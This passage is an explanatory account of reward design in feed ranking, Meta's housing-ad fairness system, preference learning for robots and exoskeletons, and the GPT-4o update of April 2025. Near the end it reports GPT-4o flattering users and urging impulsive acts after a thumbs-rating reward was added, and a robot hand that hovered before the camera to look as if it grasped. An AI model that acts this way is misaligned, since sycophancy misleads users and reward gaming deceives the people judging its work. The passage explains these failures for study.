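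Among political tweets, the algorithm chose more angry ones and more that were hostile to the other political side:

| Share of political tweets | Twitter's ranking | Newest first |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 62% | 52% |
| Were hostile to the other side | 46% | 38% |

Hostility increased by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely participants' answers varied). Political tweets that the algorithm chose also made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations. Both effects are small by the usual conventions, but a regular user would experience them every day.

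Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its choices of political tweets. Ranking by engagement therefore matched what people wanted fairly well in much of the feed, but poorly for political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then reordered the collected tweets by whether each participant had said they wanted to see them. The resulting feeds had less anger and less hostility to the other side than Twitter's. But people were more inclined to want tweets from their own side, so ranking by stated preference might strengthen echo chambers. A designer who wants users to be both satisfied and exposed to opposing views would have to add another term and choose its weight.

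Nobody used the reordered feed. The researchers built it from answers participants had already given about a small set of tweets, whereas a platform would have to predict answers for posts that nobody has rated. The experiment also could not show whether people would keep using such a feed, or whether publishers would learn to tailor their posts to it.

### Predicting what people would say in a survey

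Facebook had used predicted ratings before MSI. *Showing You More Personally Informative Stories* (2016) describes asking people how informative they found stories and using the answers to predict how informative each user would find a new one. Lada and colleagues report that by 2021 the company was asking people whether a post had been worth their time and using the answers to decide how much each predicted action should count. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's index of the leaked documents, in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, lists an evaluation that used a survey about individual comments to assess changes to MSI. The 2017 research apparently lacked such a survey.

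YouTube, which once ranked videos largely by how long people watched them, has also turned to surveys. In 2021 Cristos Goodrow, who led its recommendation work, explained that YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Since few viewers answer, YouTube trains a model on the available ratings to predict the rest, and checks the model's accuracy on answers held back from training.

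Konstantina Christakopoulou and colleagues at Google, which owns YouTube, showed how a recommender could learn from such predictions in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2022). They trained two neural networks together. One predicted how satisfied a user would be with each item they had consumed, including the vast majority for which they had not answered a survey. The other chose what to recommend, and its reward depended partly on the predicted satisfaction. The researchers reported promising results on past data and in live experiments on a large commercial platform. Users' answers shaped the reward itself in this system, whereas Sony's engineers had used test drivers' opinions to adjust a formula by hand.

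Survey answers are scarce, and the people who give them may not be typical. In a 2020 paper, Christakopoulou and colleagues found that groups with higher response rates tended to give higher ratings. Suppose 10,000 people watch a video, and 6,000 of them are satisfied. If 4% of the satisfied viewers answer a survey and 2% of the others do, the platform receives 240 good ratings and 80 bad ones. Satisfaction appears to be 75% when it is 60%.

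To correct for uneven response rates, the researchers predicted how likely each person was to answer and gave more weight to answers from people who seldom do. In the example, each good rating would stand for 25 viewers and each bad one for 50, restoring the correct totals of 6,000 and 4,000. But a platform does not know in advance who was satisfied, so it has to estimate response rates from what it can observe, such as viewing history. Any remaining difference between those who answer and those who don't will still distort the result. In live tests, rankings that used the corrected predictions raised user satisfaction.

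People's judgements can also conflict with a company's other goals. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that Facebook had surveyed users about whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Staff trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and moved those posts down the feed. Users then saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The company tested and approved a weaker version that did not reduce visits. The model gave Facebook a better measure of what people thought of a post, but managers still decided how many visits to give up to act on those opinions.

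Meta does not publish its current weights. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists predictions such as how likely a user is to scroll past a post, click a link or open the list of people who reacted to it. Meta says the aim is to show people what they will find valuable, but most of the listed predictions are about behaviour. Adverts go through a separate system, and Meta later accepted a numerical target for delivering them fairly.

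### What X learns and what it sets by hand

X has published more of its formula. When the company, then called Twitter, released its ranking code in 2023, a neural network predicted ten actions that a reader might take. These were the main weights on its predictions:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Open the conversation and stay at least two minutes | 10 |
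| Visit the author's profile and like or reply to a post there | 12 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply, and the author responds to it | 75 |
| Ask to see less, or mute or block the author | −74 |
| Report the post | −369 |

The network learned the probabilities from users' behaviour, but Twitter's staff set the weights. They originally chose them so that each action contributed about equally to the average score, and later adjusted them to improve measures of the platform's performance. Replies therefore had a large weight at first partly because they are rare. If people like posts 27 times as often as they reply, weights of 0.5 for likes and 13.5 for replies make the two actions contribute equally.

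For an individual post, however, the weight still determines how many likes a reply is worth. A post with a 40% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores about 0.27 from those two actions. One with a 10% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.59. As in Facebook's formula, a reply counts the same whether it is friendly or angry. The negative weights help only if enough readers mute, block or report what they dislike, and someone enjoying an argument has little reason to do so.

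X released a new version of the code in 2026. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, now makes the predictions from each reader's past activity. X said it had removed every hand-engineered feature, meaning the inputs engineers had previously selected. But the final score is still a weighted sum, with negative weights for actions such as blocking and reporting. According to JOPR's reading of the newer code, a reply is worth ten likes, down from 27 in 2023. The network does not learn that ratio, so X apparently still sets it by hand. The network predicts only actions, which include pressing "not interested" but not answering a survey about whether a post was worth reading.

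YouTube has gone further in replacing hand-tuned weights. *Learned Ranking Function* (Yi Wu, Daryl Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, deployed on YouTube, that learns how to combine predictions of users' short-term behaviour to increase their long-term satisfaction. Earlier methods mostly tuned the settings of a handwritten formula. The new system learns the relative weights of clicks, viewing time and other behaviour, but its designers still have to define long-term satisfaction in terms the software can measure.

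## Meta's housing adverts: a numerical target for fair delivery

Adverts on Facebook and Instagram compete for space based on a different score from the one that orders posts. In 2022 Meta agreed with the US Department of Justice to adjust the advert score for housing adverts, so that the people who see an advert resemble the people it was aimed at. The agreement expressed fairness as a number with a legal limit. Meta then trained a program to meet the limit and used it on housing adverts across the United States.

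### The 2022 settlement

A landlord can aim an advert at everyone in a city and still reach an unbalanced audience, because Meta's software favours people it predicts are likely to respond. If it predicts more clicks from men, more men will see the advert.

The U.S. government sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* lists three things the lawsuit challenged: options that let advertisers choose or exclude groups, a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and the algorithms that decided who in the chosen audience would see an advert.

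Under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, Meta had already removed some targeting options and modified its lookalike tool. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later audit still found demographic bias in the modified tool. Removing protected traits from the inputs had not produced equal results, which is a good reason to set a target for the results themselves.

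The two sides filed a settlement on the same day as the lawsuit, and a court approved it on 27 June 2022. Meta denied any wrongdoing, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) contains no finding against it. The company paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act, and agreed to stop using the lookalike tool for housing. It also chose to retire the tool for employment and credit adverts, according to Cormican's (2022) notice to developers, *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*.

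Meta also had until the end of the year to build what the agreement calls a Variance Reduction System. If the two sides had not agreed on numerical targets for it, the settlement would have lapsed and the government could have returned to court. They announced the targets in January 2023.

### Fair delivery as a percentage

The target compares two sets of proportions. An impression is one display of an advert to one user. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advert on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. For a group such as women,

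eligible ratio = impressions of all adverts received by women in the eligible audience / impressions of all adverts received by the whole eligible audience

delivery ratio = impressions of this advert shown to women / all impressions of this advert

The first ratio covers the past 30 days and every advertiser. The gap between the two, added up over all the groups, gives the variance:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

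"Variance" here has a different meaning from the usual one in statistics. If the eligible ratios are 0.5 for men and 0.5 for women, and the advert's delivery ratios are 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move a tenth of all impressions from women to men.

The eligible ratio gives more weight to people who see more adverts. If an audience has 100 men who each saw 300 adverts last month and 100 women who each saw 200, the eligible ratio for men is 0.6, although half the audience is male. If 60% of an advert's impressions went to men, its variance would be zero.

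Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It estimates race from surname and postcode, using census statistics, and sorts people into four groups: Black, Hispanic, White and other.

The choice of baseline also defined what counted as fair. In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Meta's own account of the system, Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) defend the choice on the grounds that the advertiser's targeting does not depend on Meta's ranking software and keeps the adverts fairly relevant. But the baseline takes the targeting as given, so an advert aimed at a mostly White area can score perfectly while reaching mostly White people.

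The settlement sets the share of adverts whose variance must be below 10% and the share whose variance must be below 5%, so some adverts can exceed these limits. The table gives these targets and the results for January to April 2024, from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that checks Meta's compliance.

| Variance | Adverts with at least 300 impressions: target, result | Adverts with more than 1,000 impressions: target, result |
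|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2%, 94.2% | 91.7%, 95.5% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3%, 84.2% | 84.5%, 87.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1%, 81.4% | 81.0%, 82.9% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8%, 59.5% | 61.0%, 64.3% |

Meta met all eight targets, though the margins for race were only 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points. Under the 10% rule, adverts with variances of 11% and 60% count equally as failures. A company interested only in compliance would work on the adverts just over 10% and leave the worst ones alone.

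### A program that raises and lowers bids

Meta trained its system on a different measure, which has no such line. When a user is about to reach a space for an advert, the candidates enter an automated auction, and the one with the highest total bid appears. The Variance Reduction System changes one part of that bid for housing adverts:

total bid = advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality bid

The advertiser's bid reflects what the impression is worth to the advertiser, and the quality bid reflects the user's experience. In a made-up example, an advert with an advertiser's bid of 10 and a quality bid of 2 has a total of 12 and loses to a rival with a total of 14. Multiplying the advertiser's bid by 1.5 raises the advert's total to 17, so it wins.

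A program trained by reinforcement learning decides when to apply the multiplier. Its first input is a list of numbers that summarises the user's activity and leaves out sex, race and anything derived directly from them. Its second input records which groups the advert has so far under-served or over-served, but not by how much.

After each batch of impressions, the system gains one point for every impression that went to an under-served group and loses one for each that went to an over-served group. If an advert has under-served women, and 60 of the next 100 impressions go to women, the reward is 60 − 40 = 20. Meta adds random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy.

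Engineers wrote this reward as a formula, as they did for driving and racing. It gives every impression the same weight, so if an advert has under-served Black users by 15 percentage points and Hispanic users by one, an impression to either group earns the same reward of 1. The reward depends only on the make-up of each batch, not on how many batches an advert receives, how many different people see it or how much it costs the advertiser.

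The program receives only a total reward for each batch of users, which doesn't show which users helped. Timmaraju and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict a value for each user, adjusting it until the values in a batch added up to the batch's reward. The program raises the bid when the predicted value is positive. The network isn't given a user's sex or race, but to predict well it has to learn which patterns of activity are more common in the under-served group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is no different from using sex or race directly.

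One program handles sex and another handles race, and a hand-written rule combines their outputs. If the outputs conflict, the bid doesn't change. Meta tested two versions of the system. The first could only raise bids, and the second lowered them in every case where the first would have left them unchanged.

Timmaraju and colleagues measured how far each version cut the share of housing adverts with a variance above 10%:

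| Version | Sex, simulation | Sex, live test | Race, simulation | Race, live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

These figures are reductions in the share of adverts over the limit, not pass rates. If 40% of adverts had exceeded the limit for race, a 54% reduction would leave about 18% over it. The two-week live test on Meta's platforms produced worse results than the simulation, partly because the simulator does not reproduce real auctions perfectly. The paper reports no effects on cost or on the number of people reached, so it does not show what Meta's users and advertisers gave up for the improvement.

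### What the target leaves out

Imana and colleagues examined how a platform could meet the settlement's terms without giving more people access to housing adverts. In one example, a platform shows an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Men and women receive equal numbers of impressions, so the variance is zero if they make up equal shares of the eligible audience.

A platform can also reach zero variance by showing the advert to fewer people. This is levelling down, which makes groups more equal by worsening the result for the better-off group without helping the other. The next table uses invented figures for an advert whose eligible audience is half male and half female.

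| Change in delivery | Men reached | Women reached | Impressions to men | Impressions to women | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 600 | 400 | 10% |
| Move 100 impressions from men to women | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0% |
| Stop showing it to 200 men | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0% |
| Show it again to 200 of the women | 600 | 400 | 600 | 600 | 0% |

Only the second row gives more women a chance to see the advert, but the last three rows score the same. A guaranteed minimum for each group, like the minimum share of turns in Claure and colleagues' game, would at least limit how far a platform could level down.

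The targets also give every advert equal weight, so one with a million impressions counts the same as one with a thousand. Under the 81% target for race, 19% of adverts may exceed the limit, and a platform could choose the largest ones. Imana and colleagues estimated the effect of this using nearly 33,000 political adverts, for which Meta publishes data. The largest 19% accounted for about 79% of all impressions, compared with 19% if the exempt adverts were chosen at random. The estimate assumes that housing adverts vary in size in much the same way.

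The terms allow these possibilities, but they are not findings about Meta's conduct. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* states that the system will operate on all housing adverts. In Guidehouse's results, adverts with more than 1,000 impressions met the limits slightly more often than the wider group, the opposite of what would happen if Meta neglected larger adverts. But a thousand impressions is still a small campaign, so the comparison reveals little about the very largest campaigns.

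### The reviewer's checks and the end of the term

As the settlement provides, Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays its fees. The government agreed to the choice. Every four months Meta supplies figures for each advert, and Guidehouse recalculates the variances. The results in Guidehouse's June 2024 report matched Meta's exactly. Guidehouse also built an artificial dataset to test Meta's method, and found that the results were sensitive to the probability threshold Meta uses to assign someone to a racial group. Meta uses 50%, which Guidehouse considered reasonable because it is standard practice.

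The checks found that a software error had made some samples of the eligible audience too small in the first half of January 2024, and that Meta's calculation had left out some adverts that belonged to more than one special category. Guidehouse concluded that Meta would have met its targets anyway. Imana and colleagues object that the reviewer gets no information about costs and, because it runs no adverts of its own, has little means of checking the impression counts it receives.

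The settlement ran for four years, and the court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The settlement does not require Meta to keep the Variance Reduction System after that term. Meta's guidance for advertisers still covered housing adverts in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to online policies. That guidance concerns what advertisers must do, so it is not evidence that the system is still running.

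### An outside test with 36 pairs of adverts

Imana and colleagues tested the system in practice by buying adverts and running each one twice, once declared as housing and once undeclared. They had inferred from public statements that the declaration switches the system on. Meta can reject undeclared housing adverts, so they used adverts for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services instead. They expected Meta's software to favour some groups when delivering most of these adverts. The hair product, for example, is stereotypically associated with Black women.

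Combining six adverts, two traits (sex and race) and three audiences gave 36 pairs. The researchers drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and White men and women. Meta reports the region of people who see an advert but not their race, so the researchers chose only Black voters from some regions and only White voters from others, which let them infer race from region.

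The system greatly reduced the differences by race. Variance exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs without the system, but was below 10% in all 18 with it, and below 5% in 15 of them. The differences by sex were smaller to begin with, as variance was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 undeclared adverts.

But across the 36 pairs, the average number of people who saw the declared adverts was 9.82% lower, and the cost of reaching a thousand people was 12.02% higher. These are largely the same effect, because each advert had a fixed budget. A 12% rise in cost might be acceptable for a fairer audience, but it is harder to defend when the under-served group loses too.

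To look for that, the researchers examined the six pairs for the hair product by group. In four, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups, which is levelling down. Three of those four pairs compared men and women. In a fifth pair, one group lost heavily and the other did not gain as much.

The way the system combines its two programs may be part of the reason. If the version that lowers bids handles disagreements the way Timmaraju and colleagues describe, it raises the bid for a housing advert only when both programs vote to raise it, and lowers the bid otherwise. If each program voted to raise half the time, independently of the other, the system would lower three bids for every one it raised. This explanation is inferred from the published design, and an outside test cannot confirm it.

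None of the adverts in the test was for housing, and each ran for one day on a budget of $20. The system took a few hours to have an effect, so a longer campaign might give different results. The two adverts in each pair targeted separate audiences so that they wouldn't compete with each other, but other advertisers may have competed more for one audience than the other, which could account for some of the gap. Six comparisons of one hair product are too few to show how common levelling down is among housing adverts.

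The researchers also had to estimate the eligible ratios, because only Meta knows how many adverts each user has seen. They used the average delivery ratios of the declared adverts, which were 42% Black, 58% White, 45% male and 55% female. This is partly circular, because adverts consistently delivered to the wrong mix would still have been close to their own average. As a separate check, the proportions among the people Meta matched to real accounts were almost the same, at 43%, 57%, 45% and 55%. The fall in reach does not depend on these estimates.

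### Splitting the budget between groups

The loss of reach matters more because it appears to be avoidable. Imana and colleagues tested a simpler method that split each $20 budget into four separate $5 campaigns, one each for White men, White women, Black men and Black women. They compared this with a single declared campaign, again in 36 pairs.

Splitting the budget reached more Black users, more White users, more men and more women in the vast majority of comparisons, and at a lower cost per person. It is also easier to explain to an advertiser than a multiplier hidden inside an auction. But equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. The method also becomes unwieldy as traits are added. Covering two sexes, four racial groups and six age bands would take 48 campaigns.

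Advertisers seldom know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to split the budgets for them, using its existing estimates of users' race. It would then be sorting individual users by race to decide which housing adverts they see. The government's lawsuit had objected to Meta classifying users by protected traits, and Meta designed its own system to avoid using those traits for individuals. The experiment cannot settle whether a court would accept such sorting for the sake of equal access, but it does show that Meta's method is not the best available on reach and cost.

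### Letting the people affected write the rule

Meta's delivery software already learned from people's past behaviour to predict what they would click, and the government alleged that this learning introduced the bias. Surveys like those Facebook used for its news feed would be little help either, because users can say whether an advert was useful to them but cannot see the adverts that went only to other people.

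*WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, instead asked people to judge the allocation itself. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers collect surplus food and drive it to organisations that serve people in need. Sending a donation to the nearest organisation saves the volunteer time, but one further away may serve a poorer area or have waited longer for food.

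Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff all took part. Participants repeatedly chose between two possible recipients, described by facts such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation. A program fitted a model to each participant's choices, as in preference learning. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand, then decide whether the model or the rule represented them better.

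The models then voted on each donation. Every model ranked the possible recipients, and a recipient received more points the higher it was ranked. Suppose there are three recipients, with two points for first place, one for second and none for third:

| Model | Nearby shelter | Mid-distance pantry | Distant pantry in a poor area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Volunteer | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipient organisation | 0 | 1 | 2 |
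| Staff member | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The mid-distance pantry wins although only one model ranked it first. All votes count equally in this invented example, but the real system gave some groups more weight than others, so people still had to choose the weights.

Participants felt that the models represented their beliefs, and taking part made them see the process as fairer. It also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity had been making decisions. When the researchers applied the combined rule to past donations, it distributed food more fairly than the staff had. The published evaluation is evidence that people can build such a rule together, but it used only past records and participants' accounts and did not test how well the rule works over time in routine use.

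The method would be harder to apply to housing adverts. The charity's participants knew the service and could weigh one recipient against another, but Meta's system affects millions of people, many of whom will never know which adverts they missed. A vote could also favour the majority, and protection against discrimination should not depend on whether most users support it. Even if the vote were fair, a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken a rule spread across many personal models. Anyone with the impression counts can calculate the variance.

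People's judgements could still help earlier, in deciding what the legal formula should measure. A panel of renters might well object to counting a hundred impressions to one woman as equal access for women. Imana and colleagues recommend changes that would meet such objections. They suggest counting the people reached instead of impressions, applying the targets separately to small and large adverts, and guarding against levelling down, for instance by not letting total impressions fall. Regulators could write all of these into a settlement by hand, and a reviewer with the right data could check them.

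The system's weaker effect on employment and credit adverts, where Meta used it voluntarily, suggests that an enforceable numerical target matters. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product advert under each label. When they declared it as housing, Black users received 43% to 44% of its impressions. That share rose to between 55% and 60% when they declared it as employment or credit, where Meta had no legal target to meet. This was closer to the 60% to 65% that Black users received when the advert had no declaration.

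## Rewards written by hand and rewards learned from people, compared

Meta wrote its fairness target by hand, so we cannot tell from its housing adverts whether a reward learned from people would have done better. Researchers have compared the two approaches more directly on simulated robots and on exoskeletons, powered frames that help people walk. Learned rewards often did well in these experiments, but they also failed in their own ways, and one such failure reached ChatGPT users.

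### A backflip taught in under an hour

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, to do backflips. One of the researchers watched pairs of short clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. The robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time while the researcher made these choices.

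The team also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). In words, their code was

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor power + 0.05 × backward speed)

The formula rewards the robot for spinning backwards, and gives a larger reward when it is high off the ground. The robot learned to flip, but the researchers found its flip "a lot less elegant" than the one trained on their choices between clips. One possible reason is that the formula has no term for landing, which a person comparing clips would notice without having to think of it beforehand.

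This famous comparison is weak evidence. It appears in a footnote as two animations with no measurements, and the people who judged the results had also written the formula and supplied the feedback. With a third hour of work, they might have added a term for landing to the formula. The hour of feedback also excludes the time spent building the learning system, although other teams can now reuse it.

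Christiano and colleagues ran a more careful test on eight simulated robot tasks that already had written rewards. They hid the reward from the program, trained it on 700 human comparisons per task, and scored it by the hidden reward. It nearly matched programs trained on the reward itself. On a task with a four-legged robot, training on human comparisons worked better than training on comparisons computed from the written reward. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this apparently guided the robot better than the written bonus for staying upright.

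Atari games gave more mixed results, even with 5,500 comparisons each. In Enduro, a racing game, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the program trained on their feedback beat one trained on the game's own score. In Qbert, the feedback-trained program never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Feedback on this scale was cheap. The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

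Someone still has to choose the form of a learned reward. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), researchers used 300 human answers to teach Hopper, a simulated robot, to flip twice in each jump. The same training failed with a reward that scored each moment separately, because such a reward cannot depend on how many times the robot has already flipped.

Christiano and colleagues also made a small change to the robot tasks that matters for comfort. They removed the original rewards' penalties for large torques, the turning forces in the robot's joints, because someone watching a clip cannot see torque. Unlike a written reward, which can include anything a sensor records, a reward learned from clips is limited to what the clips show.

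### What exoskeleton wearers choose

People who wear an exoskeleton can feel its torque, so they can judge more than an onlooker can. But engineers usually tune these devices to reduce metabolic cost, the energy the wearer's body uses, which they estimate from the wearer's breathing. Metabolic cost is objective, but it is noisy and slow to measure, and it leaves out things wearers care about, such as comfort and balance.

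In *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans*, Young, Foss and colleagues (2017) tested whether people prefer the exoskeleton settings that save them the most energy. Ten people walked on a treadmill in a hip exoskeleton for ten minutes at each of nine settings. Four settings helped drive the leg back (extension), four helped swing it forward (flexion), and one left the power off. At each change of setting, participants nodded to show whether they preferred the new setting to the previous one.

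Their choices had no measurable relationship to energy use. Nine of the ten preferred help with flexion, although help with extension tended to save more energy. At their best timings, extension help cut metabolic energy use by an average of 8.4% compared with the unpowered device, and flexion help cut it by 6.1%. An engineer who tuned for energy alone would have picked the type of help that nearly everyone liked less. People did tend to prefer having the power on, which usually saved energy. In this small group, energy use was therefore a fair guide to whether people preferred some help to none, but a poor guide to the type they preferred.

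For some devices, the wearer's energy use is the wrong measure. The Atalante exoskeleton, made by the French company Wandercraft, moves the wearer's legs, so walking takes no effort. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, therefore asked wearers which gaits they preferred. Six able-bodied volunteers each tried 30 gaits, which differed in six ways, including step length and pelvic tilt. After each gait, they said whether they preferred it to the last one and could suggest a change, such as a longer step. A program used their answers to choose the next gait.

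The researchers then compared each wearer's predicted favourite with four random gaits, without telling the wearers that the test had begun. Four people chose the favourite every time, one chose it three times out of four, and one chose it only once. The method worked for most of the group, though four comparisons per person are few. For the person who chose the favourite only once, either the method had found the wrong gait or the person's choices were inconsistent.

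Tucker and colleagues also tried to explain the choices with a written formula. They fitted the weights of a standard sum that engineers use to plan robots' walking to five people's choices, then used it to predict the sixth person's. They tried two simpler formulas as well. One favours dynamic walking, in which the body is always falling slightly into the next step, and the other favours static balance, in which the body's weight stays over the supporting foot. The table shows the percentage of each wearer's preferences that each formula predicted. Guessing would get about 50%.

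| Formula | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, fitted to the other five | 75 | 100 | 62.5 | 75 | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| Dynamic walking | 100 | 100 | 50 | 75 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Static balance | 50 | 75 | 37.5 | 50 | 100 | 75 |

Weights learned from other people suited five of the wearers reasonably well, but they were wrong about wearer 5 nearly nine times in ten. That person wanted static balance, which the other formulas penalise. Tucker and colleagues conclude that probably no single measure captures everyone's preferences. They also write that the dynamic formula captures the preferences of five of the six wearers, but this overstates its success, since it did no better than guessing for wearer 3 and worse than guessing for wearer 6.

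Other teams have let wearers adjust the controls themselves. In a 2022 study by Ingraham and colleagues at the University of Michigan, people set the strength and timing of an ankle exoskeleton's assistance without knowing what each control did, and they reliably returned to the same settings. Experts often tune such devices by the wearer's height and weight, but neither affected the preferred settings, according to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022). The researchers did not establish how the preferred settings affect energy use.

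A 2023 study by Lee and colleagues reused those wearers' data to train a neural network to rank settings. The network then picked a promising setting for each new wearer to compare with their previous choice. University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station* reports that Skip Innovations, a spinoff of Google's parent Alphabet, has licensed the idea.

Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much energy people used when walking with exoskeleton settings they had chosen themselves, in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*. Eleven people who had never walked with an exoskeleton used a remote control to adjust four timings of a hip device until they were satisfied, which took 11 minutes on average. Their chosen timings varied by up to 22.5% of the time a stride takes. With these settings, they used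 16.6% less energy than when they wore the device without assistance and, by the researchers' estimate, about 13% less than when they walked without the device.

The researchers then moved each timing earlier or later by up to 8% of a stride and found no significant change in energy use. Near the preferred setting, then, wearers could choose the timing that felt comfortable with almost no effect on their energy use. Schäfer and colleagues did not search for each person's lowest energy use, so a setting further from the preferred one could still have used less. The participants also felt less in control of their own walking with the device helping, even at the setting they had picked, and their average score for feeling in control fell from 0.80 to 0.49 out of 1.

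Methods that learn from comparisons are getting faster. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton in 20 rounds, while Lee and colleagues' method took 50 rounds to tune four. They report 90.7% accuracy in a check of the results, and energy use about 15% lower than in unassisted walking. As in Schäfer and colleagues' study, the comparison with unassisted walking cannot show how close the preferred settings came to the most efficient ones.

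Personal tuning isn't always worthwhile. In *Characterizing the relationship between peak assistance torque and metabolic cost reduction*, a study of running with ankle exoskeletons, all the participants preferred similar, late timing. The researchers suggest that a product with one fixed timing could give everyone nearly the best energy savings. Energy use also kept falling as the torque rose, up to the limit that runners preferred, so comfort and efficiency largely coincided in this case.

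### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An exoskeleton wearer feels straight away whether a setting suits them, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice may like an answer that later harms them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

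In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. The company trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

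A new term can weaken an old one even if nobody touches the old one's weight. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can either point out the flaw or praise the plan. The scores are invented:

| Answer | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total with thumbs weight 0 | Total with thumbs weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Praises the plan | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

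The honest answer always scores one point higher than praise on the primary signal, but praise gets the higher total once the weight on thumbs ratings exceeds a third.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. But none of the evaluations used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and the trial relied on users' approval, the same kind of evidence that had helped to cause the problem. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Sony's engineers, by comparison, had taken their test drivers' impressions into account when choosing which racing agents to use.

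By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It did not say it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it described as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

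This account comes from OpenAI itself and includes no figures. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI thought each change may have contributed, so the effect of the thumbs signal cannot be separated from the others. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, noted that the company had never added such a reward before. He considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

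### How optimisation finds the errors

The same kind of failure had appeared in the 2017 experiments. Researchers trained a robot hand to grasp an object, using people's judgments of its attempts on video. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. People approved, and the learned reward correctly reflected their approval. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

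A program trained on a learned reward can exploit the reward's errors without intending to deceive anyone, because it tries many movements and repeats the ones that score well. Suppose a learned reward scores 1,000 ways of grasping, and every score is within a point of the truth except one, which is five points too high. A program that picked at random would choose that grasp about once in a thousand tries, but one that searches for the highest score will probably choose it. A learned reward can therefore predict people's choices very accurately on average and still lead to poor behaviour, just as a comfort proxy can match real comfort on ordinary trips and fail on rare ones.

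The errors have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Case | Why the reward was wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | People could not judge depth on the screen | A clearer view |
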